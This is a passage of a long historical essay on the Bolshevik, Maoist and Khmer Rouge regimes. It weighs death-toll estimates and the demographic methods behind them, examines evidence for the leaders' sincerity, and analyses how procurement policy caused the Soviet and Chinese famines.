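# Atrocities by sincere idealists who held state power

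## What were the Bolshevik, Maoist and Khmer Rouge projects, and how many people died?

The Bolsheviks, the Chinese Communist Party and the Khmer Rouge were revolutionary parties that took power in Russia, China and Cambodia in the twentieth century. Each promised to end exploitation and poverty. Tens of millions of people died under their rule, some by execution or in camps and far more from hunger. Vladimir Lenin led the Bolsheviks until his death in 1924, and Joseph Stalin eventually succeeded him. Mao Zedong led the Chinese party from before its victory in 1949 until his death in 1976. Pol Pot led the Khmer Rouge, whose formal name was the Communist Party of Kampuchea.

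The lesson of these cases for well-meaning people with overwhelming power depends on whether the leaders were sincere. If they talked about equality only to get into office, the lesson is the familiar one about keeping bad people out of government. If they believed what they said, their good intentions did little to protect the people they governed, and the explanation must be mistakes of fact, the wars around them, their moral views or temperament, or the lack of anyone able to stop them. The answer affects how far to trust any confident idealist with that much power, including one far cleverer than Lenin or Mao.

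### Marx's theory and Lenin's party

All three parties took their view of history from Karl Marx, the nineteenth-century German philosopher and economist. Marx held that the people who own land, workshops and factories live off the labour of those who own none, and that the struggle between these classes drives history from one form of society to the next. He expected the proletariat, the wage workers exploited under capitalism, to overthrow the owners, hold the means of production in common and eventually create a classless communist society. Halfin (2009), in *The Revolution Devours Its Children*, a history of Stalin's purges, stresses the bleak side of this theory, in which exploitation keeps recurring until the revolution and only a violent upheaval can end it.

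Marx used "dictatorship of the proletariat" to mean the rule of the working class during the transition from capitalism to communism. Lenin took this to mean rule without legal limits, which the workers would maintain by force against the old property-owning class.

Lenin argued in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) that workers left to themselves would fight only for better wages. To lead them further, he called for a vanguard party of disciplined, full-time revolutionaries who understood the workers' true interests. Combined with the dictatorship of the proletariat, this meant in practice that the party ruled in place of the class. Under this doctrine, a worker who disagreed with the party was wrong about what he wanted.

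A class enemy was anyone the party marked as hostile because of social origin or supposed attitude, regardless of what that person had done. "We are exterminating the bourgeoisie as a class," said Martyn Latsis, a leader of the Cheka, the Bolshevik secret police, as quoted by National Geographic. He urged his men to strike at suspected sympathisers without seeking evidence that they had acted against the Soviets. In Mao's China, the party sorted even school students into "good class" and "bad class" by family background, according to Tufts University's *China*, a case study of the Cultural Revolution.

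Collectivisation meant merging family farms into collective farms or communes under party direction. It ended private farming, which Marxists opposed on principle, and gave the state more control over procurement, the compulsory delivery of grain.

### How the parties took power and what followed

Lenin stated the goal in *The State and Revolution*, which he wrote in the summer of 1917, using Marx's formula: "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs." On 7 November of that year, armed Bolsheviks overthrew the Provisional Government in Petrograd, the Russian capital. Their first decrees dealt with peace, land and workers' control of factories, which were all popular demands (1914-1918-online, *Post-war Societies (Russian Empire)*, 2014). But the Bolsheviks won only 23.8 per cent of the vote in the only free election of the period, against 39.2 per cent for the Socialist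 Revolutionaries, whose base was among the peasants (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, 2024). When the resulting Constituent Assembly tried to convene a second time, in January 1918, Red Guards blocked it and attacked peaceful demonstrations in its support (1914-1918-online, *Russian Civil War*).

Civil war followed, and the Red Terror became official policy in September 1918. To feed the army and the towns, the government set out to take all "surplus" grain from the peasants, who responded by sowing less. By 1921 the sown area was about 35 per cent smaller than in 1916. About five million people died in that year's famine, which Markevich and colleagues attribute partly to the grain policy and partly to the fighting. Lenin retreated in 1921 with his New Economic Policy, which restored a market for farm produce and small manufacturing, though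 the party banned internal factions the same year.

By 1928 Stalin was in charge, and the retreat ended. The First Five-Year Plan set targets for rapid industrial growth at the expense of the countryside, and forced collectivisation began in late 1929. The police deported the kulaks, peasants whom the party classed as rich. Zhemkova's *The scale of Soviet political terror*, which draws on the work of the Russian human rights society Memorial, counts 752,000 people deported in 1930 and 1,275,000 in 1931. By the summer of 1932 more than 60 per cent of rural households lived on collective farms. Starvation peaked early in 1933. In the Great Purge of 1936 to 1938, Stalin's police killed much of the party's leadership and several hundred thousand less prominent people.

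Mao's stated aim was as ambitious as Lenin's. In June 1949 he wrote of a time when classes and states would die out and "mankind will enter the realm of Great Harmony", an old Confucian name for a world that everyone shares. By then his armies had nearly won a long civil war against the Nationalists, and on 1 October 1949 he proclaimed the People's Republic. The party redistributed land, then gathered the peasants into collectives by the end of 1956. A campaign against "Rightists" in 1957 weakened dissent within the party. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, which was meant to quickly make China a modern industrial nation and prepare it for communism. Famine followed and lasted until 1962.

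Mao lost standing over the famine, and in 1966 he turned on the party apparatus. The Cultural Revolution began with student Red Guards attacking teachers, officials and people from "reactionary" families. *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (Walder, 2014) found that rebels had seized power in more than three-quarters of the country's cities and counties by the end of March 1967. The army and new "revolutionary committees" took control from the rebels in 1968, and their hunt for enemies killed more people than the rebels had. Political campaigns continued until Mao's death in September 1976.

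In Cambodia, a coup in March 1970 started a civil war, which the Khmer Rouge won on 17 April 1975. Their constitution of January 1976 described a society "without rich or poor and without exploiters or exploited". They emptied the towns, put the population to work on the land and tried to reach full communism at once. From 1976 they purged their own ranks. A Vietnamese invasion drove them out of the capital on 7 January 1979, after less than four years in power.

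### Sincerity is not goodness

A leader is sincere if they believe their programme serves the good of humanity or of their people. A sincere person may still be cruel, lie to followers and want power. An idealist is a sincere person whose politics start from a picture of how society ought to be. A utopian project is an attempt to use state power to remake a whole society towards an ideal state, following a single plan. This definition includes the Great Leap Forward but excludes a commune of volunteers who can leave when they like.

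Halfin distinguishes immoral conduct, which comes from egotism, from the "hypermoral" conduct of Communists who broke every ordinary rule for the sake of humanity and were proud to denounce, torture and kill. Belief in the cause removed their scruples, so calling them sincere is not a compliment. Evidence is needed to establish how many leaders fit his description.

The word "utopian" correctly describes what the three parties were attempting, but it may not explain why they killed. Leader Maynard (2022) argues in *Ideology and Mass Killing* that killers rely on fairly conventional ideas about threats, crime and national security, and that dreams of a perfect society are not the main foundation of mass killing. In his account, an extreme worldview stretches these conventional ideas until unarmed civilians look like a danger.

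### Counting the dead

Mass killing, the deliberate killing of large numbers of non-combatants, is only part of the toll. Most of the victims starved, and a famine death belongs in a separate column unless someone intended it. Demographers therefore estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected had earlier mortality rates continued. The basic sum is simple:

deaths = starting population + births + arrivals − departures − final population

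Excess deaths are total deaths minus the number expected in a normal period. In a country at war or in famine, most of the figures needed for this calculation are poorly known.

*The boundaries of genocide* (Heuveline, 2015) estimates excess deaths in Cambodia between April 1975 and January 1979, allowing for uncertainty in the population data. It gives each of 47 unknowns, such as fertility and migration, a range of plausible values. It then projects the population forward from the 1962 census to April 1975 and backward from the 1998 census to January 1979, a hundred times in each direction. Pairing every forward projection with every backward one produces 10,000 estimates. Their median is 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21 per cent of the population at risk, and 95 per cent of them lie between 1.2 and 2.8 million. Earlier estimates, based on survivors' testimony, population counts or both,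 had no statistical margin of error. One of them extrapolated a national total of 1.67 million from about 500 family interviews with refugees.

Police files exist for Stalin's executions. Ellman (2002), in *Soviet Repression Statistics*, starts from those files and corrects for what they omit. Walder used local histories for the Cultural Revolution. The bibliographical guide *The Great Leap Forward and the Famine* gives a range of estimates for the Great Leap so wide that it needs a separate explanation.

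| Episode | Low | High | Method | Executions, as against famine and camp deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian civil-war terror, 1918–22 | 10,000 (first months only) | 1.3 million | No full count; partial records and estimates (National Geographic) | Mostly executions and massacres |
| Soviet famine, 1930–33 | 5 million | 10.8 million | Census reconstruction and death registers (Markevich and colleagues) | Famine |
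| Soviet executions and camp deaths, 1937–38 | 950,000 | 1.2 million | Police archive counts, with corrections (Ellman) | 682,000 recorded shootings; most of the rest died in detention or soon after release |
| Great Leap famine, 1958–62 | 15 million | 45 million | Mainly census reconstruction (*The Great Leap Forward and the Famine*) | Overwhelmingly famine; the totals include an unknown number of killings |
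| Cultural Revolution, 1966–71 | 1.1 million | 1.6 million | Counts from 2,213 local histories, with corrections (Walder) | Executions, deaths under interrogation, suicides and factional fighting; no famine |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1.2 million | 2.8 million | Census reconstruction by simulation (Heuveline) | 0.73 to 1.46 million violent deaths; the rest from hunger, disease and exhaustion |

The low estimates add up to about 23 million deaths and the high estimates to about 63 million. The Soviet and Chinese famines account for 85 to 90 per cent of each total, not counting the famine of 1921 or the Cambodians who starved.

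The figures for the civil-war terror are the least reliable. In Zhemkova's series, the Cheka and its successor arrested about 513,000 people from 1918 to 1922, so a toll of 1.3 million would be more than double the recorded arrests. That is not impossible, since many killings left no file and Zhemkova considers the early counts too low, but it requires a large assumption. Another common estimate, 28,000 executions a year from the end of 1917 to early 1922, gives a total under 120,000.

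The highest estimate of deaths in the Soviet famine, 10.8 million, looks too high. Ellman reads the demographic data as showing about 10 million excess deaths from all causes between 1926 and 1939, which is fewer than that estimate attributes to the famine alone. Estimates differ partly over infants whose births and deaths no one registered, and partly over definitions. The Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute's *Total Direct Famine Losses in Ukraine by Region, 1932-1934* puts Ukraine's losses at 4.5 million, which includes 3.9 million excess deaths and 0.6 million births that did not take place.

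The killings of 1937–38 are the best documented. The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*, using figures revised in 2021, reports 690,000 death sentences in sixteen months, close to the 682,000 recorded shootings in Ellman. The remaining doubt is mostly about how many prisoners died. Camp commanders released people who were about to die, which kept those deaths out of the camp statistics. Ellman's upper figure assumes that a quarter of the 644,000 prisoners released in those two years were dead by the end of 1938. Much larger numbers still circulate. Rummel's *61,911,000 Victims* attributes nearly 62 million murders to the Soviet party over its whole time in power, which is very hard to reconcile with the archives. Zhemkova counts 1.0 to 1.1 million people shot in political cases over the Soviet period.

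Walder's count for China is deliberately conservative. Where a local history mentioned deaths without giving a number, his team recorded zero, and they still counted about 274,000. He then compared published histories with internal party reports to see how many deaths the published ones omitted, and scaled up his count. His upper limit is 2.42 million, which assumes that every province suffered as badly as Guangxi, where mass killings took place in 1968. The authorities caused about three-quarters of the deaths he could tie to a particular event. *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside* (Walder and Su, 2003), an earlier study of rural areas alone, estimated 750,000 to 1.5 million deaths.

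In Cambodia, separating deaths by violence from deaths by hunger takes some inference. Heuveline compared the age and sex of the missing with the pattern that hunger and disease normally produce, and attributed the surplus to violence. More than 80 per cent of that surplus was male. His median estimate is 1.09 million violent deaths, over half the total. IRIN (2015) reported in *Did the Khmer Rouge commit genocide?* that demographers at the United Nations-backed tribunal in Phnom Penh put deaths from all causes at 1.7 to 2.2 million, which is well inside Heuveline's interval.

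### Why the Great Leap estimates differ by tens of millions

Serious demographic work on the Chinese famine began only two decades later, when researchers obtained the 1982 census. Their assumption about how many deaths went unregistered can by itself double the estimated toll. In *China's Changing Population*, the demographer Judith Banister took the official 1957 death rate of 10.8 per thousand as normal and found that the official figures for 1958–61 imply about 15 million excess deaths. When she reconstructed the population on the assumption that officials had failed to register many deaths, she got 30 million.

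The estimate also depends on which death rate is treated as normal. China had roughly 650 million people, so raising the baseline by one death per thousand lowers the four-year total of excess deaths by about 2.6 million. The recorded 1957 rate of 10.8 per thousand was very low for such a poor country. If registrars were already missing deaths that year, the true baseline was higher and the excess smaller than a comparison with the recorded rate suggests.

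Other estimates start from population totals. The Cato Institute's *There’s a mystery in China that’s decades old* projects from earlier growth that China would have had 711 million people in 1962, when it actually had 659 million. The shortfall of about 52 million includes both deaths and children who would have been born in normal years. Excluding those children leaves 36 million. Both numbers depend on the assumed growth rate. In *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), the historian Frank Dikötter compared local histories with confidential party reports, found higher tolls in the reports, and raised the national total to at least 45 million, at the upper end of the range.

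Some scholars distrust estimates of the famine's death toll. Sun (2016), in *Population Change during China's "Three Years of Hardship" (1959–1961)*, points to large discrepancies in the population statistics between 1954 and 1982 and argues that demographers have ignored migration in those years and how officials recorded it. Sun is right to question the records, but they could understate deaths as easily as overstate them. In one year of the Great Leap Forward, according to EBSCO, the government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tons when the real one was about 200 million. An estimate of 15 million dead assumes that the same government accurately recorded deaths from starvation.

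## Did the leaders believe what they said?

Historians have to infer a dead ruler's beliefs from what he said and did. If he believed in his public programme, we would expect him to have talked about it in much the same way in private, and to have endured prison or poverty for it when it had little chance of bringing him office. We would also expect him to have sometimes stuck to it in power when dropping it would have been safer for him, and to have still held to it after defeat, when he had little left to gain.

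A cynic could pass any one of these tests. People guard their private talk if they expect an informer to hear it. A young man may risk prison out of ambition or a taste for adventure. A ruler may persist with a failing policy because he can't bear to admit a mistake, and a defeated ruler may profess his beliefs to protect his reputation. The tests are more convincing when their results agree and when passing them required sacrifice. But passing a test at one time is weak evidence of later belief, since a man who went into exile for socialism at thirty may care mostly about his own position at sixty.

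### Lenin

Lenin's life before 1917 is hard to explain as careerism. He had trained as a lawyer and could have lived comfortably. Instead he became a revolutionary, was exiled to Siberia in the 1890s, and then spent most of his time in western Europe running a small, quarrelsome faction. In January 1917 he told young socialists in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution.

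In power, Lenin used much the same language in private as in public, and was sometimes harsher in private. In August 1918 he wrote to the Bolsheviks of Penza, a provincial town, ordering them to publicly hang at least a hundred kulaks. The letter stayed secret for some seventy years, and it uses the same vocabulary of class war as his published articles.

Lenin's retreat to the New Economic Policy in 1921 seems to cast more doubt on his sincerity. In Meduza's *‘Bolshevik politics was warfare’* (2023), the historian Ronald Suny says Lenin reasoned that the party would hold on to power, but that it lived in a "sea of peasants" who could destroy it if they united. Lenin gave up a policy to stay in office, but he also thought that only his party could bring socialism, so leaving office would have meant abandoning that aim.

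Lenin's last political notes are stronger evidence that he was sincere. When he was gravely ill, he advised the party to consider replacing Stalin as general secretary, the official who controlled appointments. He was too sick to profit from the change. Leon Trotsky, who lost the succession to Stalin, had an obvious interest in publicising this advice, but Stalin himself confirmed it in print in 1927, as Trotsky (1932) records. Lenin objected to Stalin and not to one-party rule, so he was not repenting.

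### Stalin

The historian Stephen Kotkin spent eleven years studying thousands of once-secret Soviet documents for his biography of Stalin. In an interview with Noden (2016), *Tracking Stalin’s Rise to Murderous Tyrant*, he said that the Communists, including Stalin, "spoke the same way behind closed doors as they ...". He concluded that Stalin held Communist convictions deeply and acted on them.

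This is good evidence against the idea that the whole leadership was pretending. A group of cynics would have had to discuss their real aims somewhere, and some of that talk should have turned up in an archive of that size. It is weaker evidence about any one man, because a lone cynic among believers would have learned to talk as they did.

The closed meetings were also less private than they sound. Gregory's *Bolshevik Discourse Before and After* describes how the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had stenographers record some sessions. Speakers edited their remarks, and the party then sent the text to the Central Committee, its larger governing body, or to a wider circle. By November 1932 the Politburo was condemning officials for criticising Stalin in private apartments and at drinking parties. From then on, anyone with doubts had good reason to use the party's language at home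 too.

Kotkin's finding is therefore most persuasive for the 1920s, when the leaders still insulted one another freely. At a Politburo meeting in September 1927, Trotsky accused Stalin of hiding Lenin's advice to remove him. Stalin's majority refused to publish the opposition's programme, saying that doing so would create a second party and destroy the dictatorship of the proletariat. The leadership later judged the transcript too sensitive to circulate. In the exchange that Gregory prints, both sides lose their tempers, but nobody suggests that socialism was a pretext.

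The notes Stalin wrote in his books support the view that he was a Marxist, but they don't show whether he believed that the particular people he had shot were enemies of socialism. Geoffrey Roberts, a historian who studied the notes, told Yale University Press in *Stalin's Library* (2025) that he had found no hint of doubt about Marxism in thousands of marked pages. He allowed for "an element of performance", since Stalin must at least have suspected that scholars would study the notes one day. Rayfield, in *Editor-in-Chief of the USSR*, a review of Roberts's book, thinks Stalin wrote them only for himself, and still finds him cryptic. Getty (2024), in another review, *Stalin's Library*, adds that the notes contain no revelations about Stalin's plans for collectivisation or terror.

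In *Just like that*, her review of Kotkin's second volume, Fitzpatrick (2018) is more sceptical. She points out that Stalin often deliberately misled people in public, and that his personal archive is "so beautifully crafted as to be a work of art". She thinks the inner man "remains unrevealed". She seems to be right about his motives for particular acts, since Kotkin could not explain why Stalin began the mass killings of 1937, when by Kotkin's account he faced no immediate threat.

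Stalin edited his papers, so his conduct is better evidence of what he believed. He spent years in tsarist prisons and in exile, including 1913 to 1917 in Siberia. At the end of the 1920s, just after beating his rivals, he forced the peasants into collective farms. Kotkin regards this as a gamble that could have ended in disaster and was saved twice by luck, with a long spring in 1930 and a good harvest in 1933. If Stalin had only wanted to stay in power, he would have had little reason to take such a risk. He also had a practical motive, though. Suny notes that peasants were withholding grain that the state wanted for the towns. Abroad, Stalin was far less bound by doctrine. In 1939 he dropped the campaign against fascism to sign a pact with Hitler, apparently without regret.

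### Belief below the top

People with much less to gain than the leaders also took up the ideology. *The Last Soviet Dreamer* (Hellbeck, 2009) draws on a large collection of diaries from the Stalin years and finds that many of the diarists had what Hellbeck calls a "utopian consciousness". They thought they were living at the start of a socialist age and would only truly exist by helping to build it. Hardly any of them managed to feel this for long. They complained that they couldn't reconcile what they saw with what the party called objective truth.

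Those complaints make the diaries more credible, because someone writing to please the police would have left out any doubts. *Soviet History During the Great Terror*, a critique of recent historical work, warns against treating official papers as a record of what people felt, because everyone knew what they could safely say aloud.

Leonid Potemkin was the exception, a young driller turned mining student who wrote with steady confidence. Hellbeck met him repeatedly between 2002 and 2007, more than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, and found him still a believer. Potemkin had discovered a large nickel field and become a deputy minister of geology in 1965, and he took offence when the editors of an anthology called him a "young unlettered careerist". Ambition may well have strengthened his faith, but it can't explain why he kept it in retirement, under a different state.

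Hellbeck also noticed how hard Potemkin worked at believing. Potemkin spent much of their conversations correcting Hellbeck's view of the Soviet past and struggling with his own weaknesses. His belief was sincere, but he actively protected it from contrary evidence. Stalin may have done something similar, which would explain the lack of doubt in his books.

### Mao and his doctor

Joining the Chinese Communist Party was a poor way for Mao to seek personal comfort. He was at its founding in 1921, when it had a few dozen members, and spent most of the next 28 years in armed struggle. During that time, the Nationalists executed his wife, Yang Kaihui, and two of his brothers died.

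Mao's speeches inside the party were blunter than his published writings but had the same aims. At a leadership meeting at Lushan in July 1959, he admitted that the Great Leap Forward had caused chaos on a grand scale and accepted responsibility. He then purged Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, who had criticised the policy, and continued it. Keeping a policy that had already hurt his standing suggests conviction, but it could equally have been pride, since by then any retreat would have proved Peng right.

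Mao seemed to want to know what was happening. That spring he complained that even Liu Shaoqi, his second-in-command, did not dare speak frankly to him. The political scientist Frederick Teiwes notes in *Seeking the Historical Mao* (1996) that Mao sent household staff to investigate. A ruler who knew his programme was a sham would have had less need to check on it, although even a cynical ruler would want to know whether trouble was coming.

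The best-known witness against Mao is his personal physician, Li Zhisui, who published *The Private Life of Chairman Mao* in 1994. Li described a man addicted to barbiturates who held meetings naked in bed and took young women from dance parties in the leaders' compound. He came to see Mao as manipulative and indifferent to ordinary people's suffering.

It is hard to know how far to trust Li, and *Mao's Doctor Knew Too Much* (Jenne, 2026) describes several problems with his account. Li burned his diaries during the Cultural Revolution and reconstructed them from memory. His editor, Anne Thurston, spent two years turning a fragmentary manuscript into a story, and his translator claimed that the publisher had pushed for juicier material. Mao's secretary, his nurse and another doctor signed a statement that Li had lied or misremembered. They said he became Mao's doctor in 1957, not 1954, which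 matters because he describes events in between. Mao's staff had reasons to protect Mao, but *Seeking the Historical Mao* raises similar doubts from outside China. Li was away for months at several critical moments, including the second half of 1965, just before the Cultural Revolution. Some of his stories about the leadership were rumours. His disgust may also have hardened after he moved to the United States in 1988.

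Jenne trusts Li more on Mao's body than on his politics, which seems sensible, but the physical details are weak evidence of what Mao believed. Mao clearly exempted himself from the austerity he demanded of others, but plenty of sincere people do that. Li's more damaging claim is that Mao did not care who suffered. Li bases this on remembered conversations and his own reading of Mao's character. He suggests, for example, that Mao enjoyed his colleagues' illnesses. Teiwes thinks Li's own evidence suggests otherwise, since Mao believed that cancer was incurable and repeatedly resisted treatment for himself as well.

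### Pol Pot's clear conscience

In October 1997 the American journalist Nate Thayer interviewed Pol Pot in the jungle at Anlong Veng, where former followers were holding him prisoner. "I came to carry out the struggle, not to kill people," Pol Pot said, according to Thayer's account in the Phnom Penh Post. He added that his conscience was clear.

A leader's statement is evidence of belief only to the extent that a liar would have been less likely to make it. A liar worried about his place in history would have said the same things Pol Pot told the journalist Nate Thayer, so the interview proves almost nothing by itself. Thayer told Radio Free Asia, in *Pol Pot was 'strikingly charming ... until we began to talk'*, that Pol Pot "came across as very genuine", but Thayer also thought he was seeking sympathy and knew that parts of his story were false. Pol Pot called Tuol Sleng, the prison where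 his regime tortured and killed about 16,000 people, a Vietnamese propaganda exhibit. But Khmer Rouge papers show its commandant, Duch, reporting on a prisoner's torture to "the Organization", Pol Pot's official name.

Pol Pot admitted that he had ordered the killing of Son Sen, his former defence minister, and said he was sorry about the children who died with him. When Thayer asked whether he wanted to apologise for the suffering he had caused, he looked confused, had the interpreter repeat the question and answered "No". A calculated apology might have won him some of the sympathy he wanted, so his refusal suggests that he thought himself justified, or that he could not bear to think otherwise. Duch, after becoming a born-again Christian, told Thayer that he was responsible for the deaths of thousands of innocent people. His confession exposed him to prosecution, which makes it much better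 evidence of what he believed than Pol Pot's refusal.

Pol Pot also defended himself on nationalist grounds. He said his movement had made "mistakes" but had saved Cambodia from Vietnam. His party formally dissolved itself in 1981 and kept fighting as an anti-Vietnamese force, so his long years in the jungle after defeat show more loyalty to that struggle than to a classless society. Fear of Vietnam had also shaped his rule. He had close colleagues killed as Vietnamese agents, and Thayer argues that his policies left the country too weak to resist the invasion he feared. He seems to have believed the plots were real, since he acted on that belief in ways that led to his own downfall.

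### The case for ambition

Trotsky knew Stalin well and thought very little of him. In *My Life*, he grants Stalin a strong will but calls his grasp of theory primitive, and says the inner circle expected him always to play "second and third fiddle". Glotzer (1953) took up Trotsky's further charges of burning ambition, envy and a determination to dominate. Trotsky also described a ruling group growing comfortable by the mid-1920s. Its members went to the ballet, harshly criticized absent colleagues over drinks, and felt that the revolution should leave them something for themselves.

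Getty points out that the verdict that Stalin was a mediocrity came almost entirely from men he had defeated. The verdict also has no bearing on his sincerity, because a poor theorist can still believe what he says. The charge of ambition is harder to dismiss. According to Suny, Stalin's comrades and rivals in the Caucasus had noted well before 1917 that he was a good organiser and a manipulator who perhaps could not be trusted.

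Stalin seems to have lacked pity. Kotkin suggests that after collectivisation he was haunted by the party's criticism of him, not by the horrors the peasants had suffered. Fitzpatrick calls this plausible but impossible to prove. If Kotkin is right, Stalin had little feeling for the people in whose name he ruled. Pol Pot accused Son Sen, his comrade for decades, of treason. His main evidence was that Son Sen's brother had let a daughter marry into the enemy camp.

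None of this counts against the leaders' sincerity, because a person can want both power and socialism, as Trotsky himself explained. At a show trial in 1936, Stalin's prosecutor claimed that Trotsky and his alleged accomplices had no ideology beyond a thirst for power. Trotsky (1937), in *Thirst for Power*, replied that a revolutionary who does not want the state's machinery of repression for his programme is "worthless". He added that winning power may bring personal satisfaction, but only a stupid and vulgar person would want it for its own sake. Trotsky meant this as a defence, but it also shows how easily such a believer can come to love power, since he has to seek it and is allowed to enjoy it.

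Suny thinks that Stalin had always identified himself with the cause, and that by the 1930s he saw himself as the best guarantee of the socialist state. A ruler who believes this would act the same way out of ambition as out of duty. If he arrests a rival, he protects his own position and, as he sees it, socialism too. He could find out which mattered more to him only if the cause required him to step down, and he is the one who decides whether it does. Stalin faced roughly that test when Lenin advised replacing him, and he stayed. Pol Pot similarly told Thayer that the Vietnamese had wanted to assassinate him because "without me they could easily swallow up Cambodia". Honest introspection would not have helped either man much in telling these motives apart, because he could always have found a real concern for the cause.

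### How sincere was each leader?

The evidence of sincerity is strongest for Lenin. He chose an unpromising life for the sake of his programme, and he wrote much the same things about class enemies in secret as he did in print. He wanted power badly, but there is little sign that he wanted it for anything other than carrying out that programme.

Stalin was very probably a convinced Marxist all his life, but he did not believe every charge he brought against his victims. From the 1930s, his grudges and his wish to keep power were so mixed with his idea of socialism that nobody can say which led to a given arrest.

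Mao probably believed in the Great Leap when he launched it. His sincerity is less certain after Lushan, when he had so much to lose by admitting the truth. The Cultural Revolution served his stated aims, but it also attacked the officials who had sidelined him.

The evidence is thinnest for Pol Pot. He seems to have believed that he was saving Cambodia from Vietnam and that traitors surrounded him. The best evidence that he also believed in a society without rich or poor is how quickly and completely he tried to impose one.

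## How did plans for plenty cause famine in the Soviet Union and China?

Both famines began with plans to build heavy industry within a few years in countries where most people were peasants. The state paid for the new factories' foreign machinery largely by exporting food and raw materials, and it also needed grain to feed the factory workers. The leaders therefore wanted far more grain from the villages and offered them little in return. They expected large collective farms to grow more than family farms had. Harvests fell instead, but the state kept collecting grain as if they had not, and people in the villages starved.

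### The Soviet Union, 1929 to 1933

In 1928, the First Five-Year Plan set production and procurement targets for every province. According to Markevich and colleagues, the planners meant to leave peasants enough food to work, but they assumed that harvests would grow quickly everywhere. The planned procurement would leave peasants enough only if harvests did grow that quickly.

Collectivisation made plenty much less likely. The kulaks whom the police deported were often the more productive farmers. Peasants slaughtered and ate their animals before the collective farm could take them, or neglected them once they belonged to everyone. Between 1929 and 1932 the number of horses fell by 42 per cent and the number of cattle by 40 per cent. The next crops suffered because there were fewer horses to pull the ploughs and less manure to fertilise the soil. Peasants had traditionally survived bad harvests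 by eating their livestock, and now they had much less of it.

The 1931 harvest was poor. News of starvation reached Moscow, but the government did not lower its demands. Peasants who had too little left ate their seed grain, which reduced the 1932 harvest as well.

Officials published inflated harvest figures in these years because a large harvest was supposed to prove that collectivisation worked. Markevich and colleagues estimated the real harvests from a secret report for the highest officials, which gave the share of each harvest the state had taken. Officials had physically counted the grain they collected, so dividing that amount by the state's share gives the total harvest. The results for Ukraine follow.

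| Harvest year | Grain harvested (million tons) | Grain the state took (million tons) | State's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% |

The state took much less Ukrainian grain in 1932 than in 1931, but the harvest had fallen faster, so the state's share of it rose. That left rural people in Ukraine with about half a kilogram of grain each per day, including the next year's seed. By the Soviet government's own nutritional guidelines, they needed 0.78 kilograms. If the state had taken nothing, they would have had 1.01 kilograms. If Ukraine had kept its grain and also fed its own towns, everyone there would have had 0.79 kilograms a day. The other Soviet republics had about a kilogram per person per day without any Ukrainian grain.

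During the 1932 grain collection, Stalin lowered the targets while pressing officials to collect as much as possible. The state took other foods as well as grain from villages that missed their quotas, and stopped sending them manufactured goods. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus so starving peasants could not leave to look for food. The Soviet Union kept exporting grain throughout, though less than in 1930 and 1931. In 1932 Ukraine received about 15 grams of aid per person per day. Ukraine's death rate, normally about 18 per thousand a year, reached about 60 per thousand in 1933. In Russia and Belarus the rate rose from about 22 to about 30.

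### Why Ukraine suffered most

The economic historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft argue that the whole Soviet harvest fell in 1932, and that Ukraine suffered most because it was a major farming region with bad weather. Their explanation does not rely on any special hostility to Ukrainians. Another historian, Mark Tauger, also stresses natural causes.

Markevich and colleagues tested whether death rates in 1933 rose further above normal in provinces with more Ukrainians, after allowing for the size of the harvest and of the urban population. Nobody had recorded famine deaths by ethnic group, so they compared annual death rates in 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, using the 1926 census for the share of Ukrainians in each.

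If two provinces had the same weather and urban share, but one was entirely Ukrainian and the other had no Ukrainians, the model predicts 51 more deaths per thousand people in the Ukrainian one. In a normal year, about 21 people per thousand died from all causes. The size of the harvest made no clear difference. Markevich and colleagues calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other groups, famine deaths would have been 92 per cent lower in Ukraine and 77 per cent lower across the three republics.

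Procurement explains about half of this gap. In 1932 the state took a larger share of the harvest from areas with more Ukrainians. The difference between an entirely Ukrainian province and one with no Ukrainians would be 18 percentage points. The closed borders and the seizure of other foods may account for some of the rest. The gap also appears outside Ukraine and between districts of the same province, but not in the Russian famine of 1892. This makes it unlikely that Ukrainian farming methods or customs left people more vulnerable to hunger.

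The percentages are less certain than they look. The model predicts about 1.5 million famine deaths in Ukraine, well below the demographers' estimates of 2.6 to 3.9 million. It also leaves out Kazakhstan, where 1 to 1.5 million people died, because there are no reliable mortality figures. It relies on the make-up of provinces and districts rather than direct evidence of who died in them.

The study answers Davies and Wheatcroft on why the famine was worst in Ukraine, but not fully on why there was a famine at all. Comparing provinces in the same year can't show how many deaths a nationwide fall in the harvest caused. The food accounts are better evidence on that point, and they suggest that the 1932 harvest could have prevented mass starvation if the state had distributed it differently.

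The higher death rate among Ukrainians doesn't show why the state took more grain from them, and resistance to collectivisation can't be the whole explanation. Secret police reports suggest that Ukrainian provinces resisted more strongly, so a government that punished resistance everywhere would have hurt Ukrainians most. But the targets published in 1928, before forced collectivisation began, already left Ukrainian areas with less grain than other areas that had the same production target.

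### The Great Leap Forward

China's grain collection system closely resembled the Soviet one. From 1953 the state was the only legal buyer and seller of grain. In 1958 the party merged the collectives into much larger people's communes. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes how peasants in the communes ate in communal kitchens and could not keep private stores of grain. By then they received no wages or cash rewards for effort. A family that worked harder ate no better, and it had no grain of its own if the kitchen ran out. The government also stopped peasants from moving elsewhere.

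In November 1957 Mao declared that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years. He forced Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who were in charge of economic planning, to confess that they had been too cautious, and hesitant provincial leaders lost their posts. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes the rush into industry that followed. About 41 million people, a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958. About 17 million of them went to work in iron, steel and other heavy industries in the countryside, often at small furnaces that produced poor metal. Another 16 million moved to the cities. In some places the autumn crop of 1958 rotted because too few people were left to harvest it.

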